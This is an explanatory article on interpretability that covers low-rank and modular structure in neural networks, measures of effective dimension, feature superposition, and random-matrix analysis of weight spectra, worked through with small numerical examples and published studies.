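# Low-dimensional structure and modularity in trained neural networks

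## Parameters, activations and the two claims about trained networks

Low-dimensional structure and modularity are two properties that researchers look for inside trained neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or a numerical code for a piece of text, into another, such as a score for each possible next word. Its parameters, also called weights, are adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of them. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones.

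People often make two claims about trained neural networks. The first is that what a network has learned occupies far fewer dimensions than its parameter count suggests. The second is that its computation divides into modules, parts that each do an identifiable job and depend little on the rest. A network small enough to print in full can illustrate most of the terms needed to discuss both claims.

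### A network with eight parameters

A neural network is built from units. According to the teaching slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and one more number, the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The simplest such function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Several units that take the same inputs form a layer. Their weights fit into a matrix, a table with one row per unit, so a layer multiplies its inputs by this matrix, adds the biases, and applies a ReLU to each resulting number.

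Suppose a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This is the "exclusive or" function, XOR. No single-layer network can compute it, but one hidden layer between input and output is enough, as the textbook chapter *Breaking Through* explains. These eight numbers do the job:

```
hidden weights W     hidden biases     output weights
     1   1                 0                  1
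     1   1                −1                 −2
```

| Input | Hidden layer before the ReLU | Hidden layer after the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The eight numbers in the block are the parameters, which stay the same for every input when the network is in use. The numbers in the two middle columns of the table are activations, the values a network computes internally for a particular input, so they change from row to row.

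A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as (2, 1), and can be drawn as an arrow from the origin with a length and a direction. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding some chosen vectors. For example, the multiples of (1, 1) form a line through the origin, which is a one-dimensional subspace of the plane. The same definition applies in a space of several thousand dimensions, where a subspace can have any number of dimensions up to that total.

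The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The two rows of W are identical, so multiplying any vector by W gives a multiple of (1, 1); the vector (3, 5), for example, becomes (8, 8). W therefore has rank one. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches vectors along independent directions, and are listed largest first. W doubles every vector that lies along (1, 1) and sends every vector along (1, −1) to zero, so its singular values are 2 and 0. W preserves the sum of the two inputs but not which of them was on, and the sum is enough to compute XOR.

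The low rank of the weights does not carry over to the activations. Before the ReLU, the hidden vectors (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1) lie on one straight line. The ReLU changes them to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Because these points are not on one line, the output weights can separate the middle case from the two outer ones. *Breaking Through* similarly describes hidden layers as moving the inputs into new coordinates where inseparable classes become separable.

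### The residual stream and fine-tuning

Most large language models are transformers, which *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for them. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. Each component reads this vector and adds its output to it, whereas each layer of the XOR network replaces the vector it receives. The running total is called the residual stream, which McCormick (2025) compares to an assembly line running straight from input to output. If the XOR network worked this way, its hidden layer would add its activations (2, 1) to the input (1, 1) and pass on (3, 2). The two main kinds of component are attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small networks like the XOR network), which work on one position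 at a time.

A direction in the residual stream can correspond to something a person would recognise. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues took pairs of examples that did and did not show some behaviour, such as hallucinated and factual answers, and averaged the differences between their residual stream activations to get a vector. Adding this vector at every token position after the user's prompt, with a positive or negative coefficient, strengthened or weakened the behaviour. The method changes activations without changing any parameters.

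Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the parameters themselves. It is further training of an already trained network on a narrower task. As a toy example, suppose the XOR network should now output 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Changing the second output weight from −2 to −1 is enough, because the input (1, 1) then gives 2 − 1 = 1 and the other three outputs stay the same. Written as a vector, this change has eight entries, seven of which are zero.

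### Networks as compressed and modular graphs

Nina Panickssery, first author of the steering work, made both claims in a short post on 14 November 2023, under the name Nina Rimsky. In *A framing for interpretability*, Rimsky (2023) argued that one can rewrite a neural network as a computational graph that is more compressed and more modular than the raw parameters. A computational graph is a diagram of a calculation in which each node uses the results of earlier nodes. Rimsky called this framing "handwavy and high-level", and the post reports no experiment.

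Rimsky's claim that the most advanced networks have more parameters than "true effective dimensions" was not meant to hold for every sensible definition of that term. What counts as a dimension depends on which idealised object one is looking for in the network. For many of the questions people ask about a network, there will be fewer dimensions than parameters, because compressing means choosing a signal and discarding the rest as noise.

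For example, suppose training the XOR network had ended with 1.1 in the bottom right corner of W instead of 1. W would then have rank two, with singular values of about 2.05 and 0.05, and the outputs for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) would be 0, 1, 0.8 and −0.2. Deleting the weak direction changes the outputs to 0, 0.93, 0.87 and −0.2. Rounding to the nearest whole number still gives the right XOR answers, so for that purpose the layer is one-dimensional. But when only one input is on, the gap between 1 and 0.8 also shows which one it is. Deleting the weak direction shrinks this gap from 0.2 to about 0.06, so that direction held most of the signal for telling the two inputs apart.

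Rimsky compared modularity to well-organised code, with its separate functions and reusable pieces, and sketched how one might look for both low-dimensional structure and modularity in a transformer. The first step is to divide the parameters into chunks, such as one for each attention head and each MLP layer. Each chunk is a channel that reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. Near a given input, gradients (the rates at which the outputs change as the inputs change) give a linear approximation of the channel. A low-rank version of that approximation identifies the small subspace on which the channel's output mostly depends and the small subspace it writes to. Comparing the subspace one channel writes to with those other channels read from should show which channels communicate. Running different kinds of data through the network should show which channels each kind uses.

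The low-rank step relies on compression, and the comparison of subspaces relies on modularity. The procedure could succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, if every channel read from and wrote to the same few directions, each channel would have a short description, but all the channels would be connected to each other.

Nobody can test a network on every possible input, so anyone who wants assurance about its behaviour needs a description short enough to check. Low-dimensional structure shortens that description. Modularity would let them work out what one part does and rely on that result while studying the next.

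### Two objections

Rimsky added that we have a good idea of which signals we care about. A commenter under the post found this either dubious or trivially true, arguing that what matters is which signals we *should* care about, and that it is unclear whether anyone knows. The modified XOR network supports this objection, because its weak direction can be read either as noise or as carrying the answer, and we can't tell from the singular values which reading is right.

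The same difficulty came up in a discussion of an earlier post, *Take 1* (Steiner, 2022), which argued that humans will not reverse-engineer advanced AI systems in fine detail. One reader replied that perhaps 20% of a network's circuits do 80% of the work, so understanding those would be a large step. Steiner accepted this if "work" means reducing loss, the network's error score, but called it misleading because a lot of important processing in language models goes into the last 0.01 bits of loss. Loss is the obvious signal to use because training minimises it. If Steiner is right, a compressed version of a network could keep nearly all of the performance that loss measures but omit abilities that a safety auditor would most want to see.

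Another commenter under the 2023 post thought that the network is already the compressed version, because the world is complicated and training rewards a network for representing as much of it as possible. The commenter drew this from research on superposition, in which, as Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues put it, networks linearly represent more concepts than they have neurons. A complete list of the concepts would then be longer than the activation vector that represents them, so writing them out would lengthen the network's description. This is a strong reason to doubt that a short account could cover everything a network does. It is a weaker objection to the qualified claim, which concerns one chosen question at a time, because a network may represent a great many concepts and still use only a handful of them to decide, say, whether a verb should be singular.

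Steiner raised a similar doubt about modules, arguing that neural networks "leak": many things are weakly connected to many other things, and these weak connections matter for performance. As evidence, Steiner's post cites a talk which reported that the vast majority of attention heads in a transformer have many weak connections, but then focused on the few strong ones because they are easiest to interpret. Steiner predicted that swapping "dog" and "cat" inside an image classifier would prove brittle, with some information getting through by routes nobody had accounted for. An experiment could test this prediction.

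### Either property without the other

Two matrices, each with four inputs and four outputs, are enough to show that the claims are independent. Here, a group of outputs forms a module if it depends only on its own group of inputs.

```
      A                     B
1   1   1   1         1   1   0   0
1   1   1   1         1  −1   0   0
1   1   1   1         0   0   1   1
1   1   1   1         0   0   1  −1
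```

Matrix A is low-dimensional but not modular. It has rank one, with singular values 4, 0, 0 and 0. Each output is the sum of all four inputs, so a single number describes everything the matrix produces. But changing any input changes every output, so the outputs cannot be divided into groups and studied separately.

Matrix B is modular but not low-dimensional. It is block-diagonal, meaning that its nonzero entries sit in square blocks along the diagonal. Its first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs and its last two only on the last two, so one could delete the lower block without affecting the upper. B has full rank, and its four singular values all equal the square root of 2, about 1.41, so there is no weaker direction to remove.

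The two claims are easy to confuse because both kinds of structure can make a matrix compressible. B needs only eight numbers, since its other eight entries are zero. A rank-one matrix of the same size also needs only eight, four for a column and four for a row, whose product gives all sixteen entries. The two matrices therefore compress equally well by description length, although counting dimensions by rank still distinguishes them. Recent theory also links the two ideas. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of a good explanation on both composition from parts and minimum description length, a principle that favours the shortest full description.

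Judgments of modularity also depend on the choice of coordinates. With suitable new axes for its inputs and outputs, any matrix becomes diagonal, meaning that it acts as a set of channels that each turn one number into one number. A becomes one channel of strength 4 and three of strength 0. Axes inside a network cannot be changed as freely, because a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and generally gives a different result after a rotation. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* notes that such functions often encourage features (properties of the input that the network represents) to line up with single neurons, though many neurons cannot be interpreted this way. Olah treats splitting activations into features that make sense one by one as the more basic problem, because understanding a network at all depends on it, and modularity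 may then make the work easier.

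## Four meanings of "dimension"

Rimsky's phrase "effective dimensions" could refer to at least four quantities: the number of perpendicular directions over which a network's activations spread, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set those activations form, the number of parameters that training must adjust to learn a task, or the number of features that the activations represent. These numbers often differ, even for the same small network.

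### Linear dimension

To measure linear dimension, one records a layer's activations on many inputs and subtracts their average. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. Listed from largest to smallest, they form its spectrum.

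Suppose the spectrum is 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, with no variance in any other direction. The total is 8, so the strong direction holds a share p of 1/2 and each weak direction holds 1/8.

| Count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of nonzero eigenvalues | 5 |
| 90% variance count | directions needed to reach 7.2 out of 8 | 5 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | exp(−Σ p ln p) = exp(½ ln 2 + ½ ln 8) | 4 |
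| Participation ratio | (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares) = 64/20 | 3.2 |
| Largest-eigenvalue count | sum of eigenvalues / largest eigenvalue = 8/4 | 2 |

The four counts differ in how they combine two numbers, 2 and 8. A unit of variance picked at random is equally likely to come from the strong direction or from one of the weak ones. If the same total variance were split into directions that each held as much as the one it came from, there would be 2 directions in the first case and 8 in the second. The rank is the ordinary average of 2 and 8. The effective rank is their geometric mean, the square root of 16. The participation ratio is their harmonic mean, which is the closest of the three means to the smaller number and so responds most to the strong direction. The largest-eigenvalue count depends only on the 2. All four counts would agree if the nonzero eigenvalues were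 equal.

The 90% count depends on an arbitrary cutoff. The first four directions hold 87.5% of the variance, so a cutoff of 87% would give 4. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) avoids choosing a cutoff by using the participation ratio, which has long been common in physics. According to Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, if the participation ratio is used as the number of top directions to keep, those directions typically hold 70–80% of the variance. Here the top three hold 75%.

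The choice of formula can greatly change the measured dimension of real data. In *Effective Dimensionality*, Del Giudice (2020) analysed 30 personality scores from 617,180 people and got an entropy-based count of 17.5, a participation ratio of 10.8 and a largest-eigenvalue count of 4.4. Del Giudice recommends the entropy-based count for general use and the participation ratio as a conservative alternative, and advises against relying on the largest eigenvalue alone.

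The same formula can give different answers for the covariance matrix and the matrix of recorded activations. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, computed the entropy from a matrix's singular values. A covariance matrix's singular values are its eigenvalues, and in the example the formula gives 4. The activation matrix's singular values are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, so the formula gives about 4.76.

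Noise inflates all these counts. Suppose the five directions lie in a 100-dimensional layer, and noise adds a variance of 0.1 in every direction. The rank rises to 100, the 90% count to 82, the effective rank to 43 and the participation ratio to 14.3, although the signal has not changed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem for vectors averaged over the contexts in which a token appears. The variance that causes the noise differed by a factor of 700 between networks trained from different random starting points, so their raw participation ratios were not comparable. The remedy was to split the contexts into two halves and compute the ratio from what the halves share, since noise that is independent between the halves cancels.

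Small samples usually have the opposite effect, lowering the measured participation ratio. Under some simplifying assumptions, Chun and colleagues found that the reciprocal of the measured ratio is roughly 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of neurons sampled) + 1/(true ratio). With a true ratio of 100, 200 inputs and 1,000 sampled neurons, the measured ratio would be about 62.5. Their correction leaves out the terms that pair an input or a neuron with itself, because those terms cause the bias.

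### Local dimension

Suppose the activations spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. The variance is 1/2 along each of the plane's two axes, so the rank, the effective rank and the participation ratio are all 2. But a single number, the angle, locates a point on the circle, so the circle's local dimension is 1.

The pointwise dimension makes this idea precise. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, define it at a point x as

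```
d(x) = limit, as r shrinks to 0, of   log μ(B(x, r)) / log r
```

where μ(B(x, r)) is the share of the data within distance r of x. On the circle this share is about r/π for small r, so halving r halves it, and the limit is 1. For a filled disc of radius 1, the share around an inner point is r². Halving r then quarters the share, and the limit is 2. The linear counts give 2 for both shapes and so can't tell the circle from the disc. The limit itself is hard to reach with real data (on the circle the formula still gives 1.25 at r = 0.01), so practical estimators compare distances between nearest neighbours instead.

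A curve can have any number of linear dimensions. If a layer's activations are cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to sin 50θ, they trace a closed curve as θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees. The curve's local dimension is 1, but it has equal variance along 100 perpendicular directions. Local dimension never exceeds the rank, but it can exceed an entropy-based count. Del Giudice gives the example of a long, thin solid ellipsoid with a local dimension of 3 and an entropy-based count of 1.5.

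The strict definition gives language models a dimension of zero. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a model can produce only a countable set of activation vectors, and Schulte and Rügamer prove that such a set has pointwise dimension 0. For example, if a single point carries 1% of the data, the share of data within distance r of it never falls below 1%. As r shrinks, log r grows in magnitude without limit, so the ratio of the log of that share to log r goes to zero. A nonzero estimate for a language model therefore describes how its activations are spaced at the distances found in the sample, which may be useful but isn't the quantity in the definition.

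### Free parameters

The dimension of the activations doesn't determine how many parameters a task requires. Suppose a final layer computes ax + by + c from a point (x, y) on the circle. Training it to raise every output by the same amount requires one free parameter, c, while training it to compute an arbitrary function of this form requires all three. The activations lie on the same circle in both cases, with linear dimension 2 and local dimension 1.

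Researchers measure intrinsic dimension by training a network only within random subspaces of its parameter space and finding the smallest subspace that reaches a set share of the performance it gets when all parameters are trained. A related quantity, the local learning coefficient, describes how flat the loss is around a trained network.

### Features in superposition

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed this with small networks that compress a list of feature values into a narrow layer and then try to reconstruct the list. Each feature has its own direction in the narrow layer, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To recover a feature's value, the network takes the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, adds a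 bias and applies a ReLU.

Each artificial feature was zero with a set probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. At 0% sparsity, it represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. At 80%, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

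The simplest case is an opposed pair. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider two features that are each either 0 or 1 and share one dimension, with an activation equal to the first minus the second. A positive activation means only the first is on, and a negative one means only the second is on. Sharing fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero. If each is on with probability p, independently of the other, the total expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p. At p = 0.01, sharing gives an error of 0.0002, while dropping a feature gives 0.01.

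Without the ReLU, the best linear readout of the pair explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that a purely linear network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

In a pentagon the interference is more complicated. If one feature is on at full strength, the dot products are 1 with its own unit vector, 0.31 with the two vectors 72 degrees away, and −0.81 with the two 144 degrees away. The ReLU removes the negative values. A negative bias can remove the 0.31s too, but it also shrinks the true signal. Longer feature vectors can make up for this at full strength, but a feature at half strength would then come out as 0.28 instead of 0.5.

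The arrangement fails when two non-neighbouring features are on together. Each gets a dot product of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them gets 0.62. If each feature is on for 10% of inputs, two or more coincide on about 8% of inputs. At 1% each, they coincide on about one input in a thousand. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever it occurs, but sharing dimensions causes serious errors only when features coincide, so rare features can share with few serious errors.

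Elhage and colleagues also calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. For unit vectors, this is 1 divided by the sum of the squared dot products between the feature's direction and every feature's direction, including its own. The fraction is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, 1/2 for a feature in an opposed pair, and 2/5 for a feature in a pentagon. The fractions never add up to more than the rank, so superposition only divides the available dimensions. No arrangement of five unit vectors in a plane has less total squared overlap than the pentagon.

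The four kinds of count differ in this network. If the features are independent and equally common, the activations have equal variance in two directions, so the participation ratio is 2. The local dimension is 0 where no feature is on, 1 where one is on, and 2 where two or more are. The network represents five features and has 15 parameters, of which training needs at most 14, because rotating the whole pentagon leaves the outputs unchanged.

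In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude, and *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But a layer can't use exponentially many features at once. As Shi and colleagues explain, a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number active together. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each vector needs a width roughly proportional to that number. A single layer has only a linear map and a simple nonlinear function, with no such search procedure, so the smaller figure may not apply to it.

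### What later work changed

Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how far their results applied to real networks, and suspected that the neat polygons were partly an artefact of the setup. Later experiments changed the setup and often got different arrangements.

The original networks trained on an endless supply of fresh data. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, instead used fixed training sets, with 10,000 features and two dimensions. On small training sets, the network arranged the training examples into a polygon, and the feature directions looked disordered. On large ones, it arranged five features into a pentagon and largely left out the other 9,995. In a follow-up experiment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found that networks switched to storing general features once each feature had appeared about ten times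 in the training set. A description that assumes general features would therefore be wrong for a network that had memorised its data.

Coding theory gives a benchmark for how tightly features could be packed. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculated that an ideal code needs about *p* dimensions per feature, where *p* is the fraction of the time a feature is active. They found that this fit the results of Elhage and colleagues well, except in ranges of sparsity where the network kept to one arrangement, such as opposed pairs. At 10% activity, the pentagon uses 0.4 of a dimension per feature, while an ideal code would need about 0.1.

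The view of interference has changed the most. Early experiments treated it mostly as a cost because most of them used unrelated features, though Elhage and colleagues had already seen correlated features end up side by side when there was no room to make them perpendicular. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained networks on records of which words occur in passages of internet text, and found that overlap between words that tend to occur together can help recover them. Networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, used this overlap more, and related words formed clusters and rings like those seen in real language models. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share a subspace because they are related, and treating all overlap as noise would lose the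 information about how they are related.

The definition of superposition has also become stricter. Elhage and colleagues counted a linear representation as superposed whenever it had more features than independent directions. Shi and colleagues also require that a decoder can recover the features to within a stated error. Simple measures such as the one in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) don't test for this. That measure divides the sum of the squared weights by the number of dimensions. It gives 2.5 features per dimension for a pentagon of unit vectors in the plane, and it would give the same for five random unit vectors there, whether or not the features could be recovered.

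In a real language model, nobody knows the feature directions in advance. Researchers often estimate them with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of a long list. Sparse autoencoders can split one feature into several, as Shi and colleagues report, and some concepts occupy several dimensions or a curve instead of a single direction. The estimated number of features therefore depends partly on the method used.

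### Where the counts mislead

One very large direction can make data look low-dimensional by some measures, even when many other directions are present. Take a spectrum with one eigenvalue of 900 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1. The rank is 101, but the 90% count is 1, the participation ratio is 1.2 and the effective rank is 2.2. Without the large direction, the participation ratio and effective rank both rise to 100. The large direction may carry little information about any particular input. In Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine of about 0.8 between activations from different prompts. If all vectors were scaled to the same length, about 80% of their total squared length would lie along one shared direction. The participation ratio computed without subtracting the average could then not exceed about 1.6, however the rest of the squared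 length was distributed.

Rescaling coordinates can change some dimension counts without changing what the network does. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible linear map to a layer's activations and undoing it in the weights applied to them gives an identical model. This works wherever the activations feed only into linear maps. If the variance spectrum is 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, halving the strongest coordinate and doubling the weights applied to it leaves every output the same but raises the participation ratio from 3.2 to 5. Multiplying that coordinate by 10 instead, with the weights adjusted to match, lowers the ratio to 1.02. The rank stays at 5 in both cases. Rescaling doesn't change local dimension either, since a stretched circle is still a curve.

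Even in layers with ReLUs, one can rescale single neurons by a positive factor. Scaling every coordinate to the same variance first, as Del Giudice suggests when the units are arbitrary, removes the effect of this rescaling but also discards any real differences in strength between coordinates.

Overlap between features also depends on the scale. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) argues more generally that overlap depends on how one measures lengths and angles. Five features in two dimensions will overlap under any scaling, but how much each pair overlaps is partly a matter of convention.

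Finally, the output may depend on a direction with hardly any variance. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98. The direction of their sum then holds 99% of the variance and the direction of their difference holds 1%, so the participation ratio is 1.02. When Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network too few dimensions to represent such pairs fully, it kept the shared component and dropped the difference, which minimized the error in reconstructing the inputs. But if the task is to tell which feature is larger, only the difference matters, and the next layer can amplify it with large weights. To find out whether a weak direction matters, one has to remove it, run the rest of the network and see whether the answers change.

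## Signal and noise in weight matrices

As with activations, we can ask which directions in a weight matrix can be deleted without changing what the network does. A possible shortcut uses the fact that the matrix's entries start out as random numbers. We can calculate which singular values chance alone would produce, then look for larger ones after training. Under this rule, the larger singular values count as signal and the rest as noise.

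### The band that noise fills

Even a random matrix stretches some directions more than others. Suppose a matrix has N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ². Squaring its M singular values and dividing them by N gives M eigenvalues that average about σ². In a large matrix, these eigenvalues fill a band with sharp edges:

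```
lower edge = σ²(1 − √c)²
upper edge = σ²(1 + √c)²        where c = M/N
```

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law (1967), which also gives the density of eigenvalues at each point λ in the band as √((upper edge − λ)(λ − lower edge)) / (2πcσ²λ). *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) used the law as a null model for trained networks, giving the spectrum expected if training had added no structure to a weight matrix.

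A matrix with 4,000 rows, 1,000 columns and unit noise has an aspect ratio c of 0.25, so its band runs from 0.25 to 2.25. For a square matrix the band runs from 0 to 4, so a square random matrix shrinks some directions almost to zero even before training.

### When a planted signal shows

Now add a rank-one signal to the noise. Let its strength θ be its squared singular value divided by N. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, give the position of the largest eigenvalue of the sum:

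```
if θ > σ²√c:    (θ + σ²)(θ + cσ²) / θ
otherwise:      the upper edge of the band
```

In the example the threshold is 0.5. A signal of strength 1 produces an eigenvalue at 2 × 1.25 / 1 = 2.5, just outside the band, although it contributes only about 0.1% of the sum of the squared entries. A signal of strength 0.4 still acts on every input, but it isn't visible in the spectrum because the largest eigenvalue stays at 2.25, the same as for pure noise.

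Some sources state the threshold for the total eigenvalue along the signal's direction, σ² + θ, which includes the noise. The threshold is then σ²(1 + √c), or 1.5 in the example, and is equivalent to the threshold for θ alone. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) mixes the two conventions by defining θ as the added strength but giving the threshold for the total. A reader who applied that formula to θ in the example would wrongly conclude that a signal of strength 1 is invisible.

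Even when a signal is visible above the noise, the observed direction only partly matches the planted one. At strength 1, a formula in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) gives a squared cosine of only 0.6 between the two directions on the matrix's 1,000-dimensional side. Signals also make each other harder to detect. By Forner and colleagues' approximation, if 1% of the directions carry signals of equal strength, the group separates from the noise only above a strength of roughly 0.7.

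### Applying the threshold to a trained matrix

Nobody knows the noise level of a trained matrix in advance, so the procedure starts by estimating it. Nishikawa and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Estimate σ² by fitting the law to the bulk of the spectrum, where signals should have little influence.
2. Compute the upper edge and raise it slightly, because the largest eigenvalue of a finite random matrix fluctuates. For the 4,000 by 1,000 example, their settings raise it by about 0.004. *SETOL* (2025) uses a correction of the same kind.
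3. Count the singular values above the edge.
4. Set the others to zero and rebuild the matrix.
5. Run the network with the rebuilt matrix and measure its accuracy or loss.

They applied this to small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), each with ten classes.

| Layer | Singular values | Outliers, digits | Outliers, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
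| Fully connected network, layer 1 | 1,024 | 51 | 226 |
| Fully connected network, layer 2 | 512 | 20 | 95 |
| Fully connected network, layer 3 | 350 | 10 | 61 |
| AlexNet, third convolutional layer | 576 | 42 | 85 |
| AlexNet, second fully connected layer | 4,096 | 11 | 10 |

Most layers had more outliers after training on the harder task. AlexNet's large fully connected layer had only about as many outliers as there were classes. LeNet still classified 76.3% of the photographs correctly after all its layers were truncated. These were favourable cases, because the experimenters chose kinds of network whose spectra had earlier fitted the null model fairly well.

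That earlier evidence came from *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022), which examined the gaps between neighbouring singular values and the entries of the singular vectors in several image classifiers. Most of these gaps and entries behaved as they would in a random matrix, and the departures were mainly at the largest singular values. This supported the picture of a low-rank signal on top of a random bulk.

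### Outliers by matrix type and layer

In transformers, signal and noise vary with the type of weight matrix. An attention head uses query and key matrices to choose which token positions to read, a value matrix to select what to copy, and an output matrix to write the result into the residual stream. Each MLP layer has an up-projection matrix into its hidden units and a down-projection matrix out of them.

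*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the singular values of weight matrices in three language models, BERT-base, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, with the Marchenko–Pastur law. In all three, query matrices had large outliers, while attention-output matrices stayed close to the band the law predicts for random matrices. In Pythia, block 20, near the output, had many more large singular values than block 2. Pythia's up- and down-projection matrices had singular values both above and below the band.

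The outlying directions also aligned with the data. Staats and colleagues compared each singular vector with the principal directions of the activations that enter the matrix. In BERT's tenth block, up-projection vectors beyond either edge had a cosine above 0.5 with some principal direction. A random vector in that 768-dimensional space would have a best match of around 0.1. In Pythia, the large singular directions began to align with principal directions within the first 1,000 training updates, and the smallest ones only late in training.

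*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) reports outlier counts for 11 transformers. In LLaMA-2-7B, an average of 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values in each query matrix were outliers, as were 1,392 in each value matrix. These counts are probably far too high, because the noise estimate divides the median squared singular value by 1 + N/M. With the usual formula for the edge, this estimate puts the edge of a purely random square matrix at about a third of its true value. About 31% of that matrix's singular values would then count as outliers, compared with the 34% to 37% reported for LLaMA-2-7B.

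Comparing matrices of the same shape is safer. In LLaMA-3-8B, key and value matrices both have 1,024 singular values, of which, by this method, 341 are outliers in the key matrices and 219 in the value matrices. The studies found opposite trends with depth. Dewage and colleagues found that the outliers' share of the squared singular values fell from early to late layers, while Pythia had more large singular values in late layers.

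Matrices in the same network can differ widely in how well they fit the Marchenko-Pastur law. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) shows two matrices from one image transformer. One fits almost perfectly, with 99.73% of its spectrum in the band, while the other fits poorly, with 73%.

### Removing parts of the spectrum

Staats and colleagues tested the rule by removing singular values from the weight matrices of Pythia-410M. They ranked each matrix's singular values, divided them into ten groups of equal size, and set one group to zero in all matrices of one type. They then measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books. Perplexity is a score of how badly the model predicts text.

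Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did substantial damage in every type of matrix. In query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller singular values did steadily less damage. Attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall. In the up- and down-projections, however, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle, so ranking these singular values by size does not rank them by importance.

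A further experiment used BERT and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Deleting the smallest tenth from all matrices except the embeddings left accuracy within the spread of five runs when done before fine-tuning, but cut it sharply when done afterward. Deleting the largest tenth severely reduced accuracy in either order, and brought it close to guessing when done after fine-tuning.

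Staats and colleagues concluded that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. They used this to explain why one earlier study found them essential after fine-tuning, while another improved some scores by removing them from models without further training. They also warned that pruning could undo a model's alignment, though they did not test this.

The experiment doesn't show whether the deleted values were useless or merely replaceable, because fine-tuning could repair the damage when deletion came first. Pythia's small values also mattered without any fine-tuning.

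Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show more clearly that random weights can still be useful. They trained one network normally, to 53% accuracy, and another in a "lazy" regime where weights barely change, to 44%. Deleting the smallest 20% of singular values from the three layers with 512 singular values each hardly affected the normal network but clearly hurt the lazy one, whose weights were closer to pure noise. They then trained a network with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. It reached 46% accuracy, against 53.5% for a fully trained counterpart. When they zeroed singular values making up 80% of the total in those two layers, the frozen network's accuracy fell to chance, while the fully trained network's accuracy stayed at about 50%.

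The later layers had learned to use the particular random output of the frozen, untrained layers, so deleting the "noise" destroyed the input that the rest of the network relied on.

Dewage and colleagues deleted parts of much larger models and tested them on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). Random guessing scores about 25% on HellaSwag and MMLU and 50% on PIQA.

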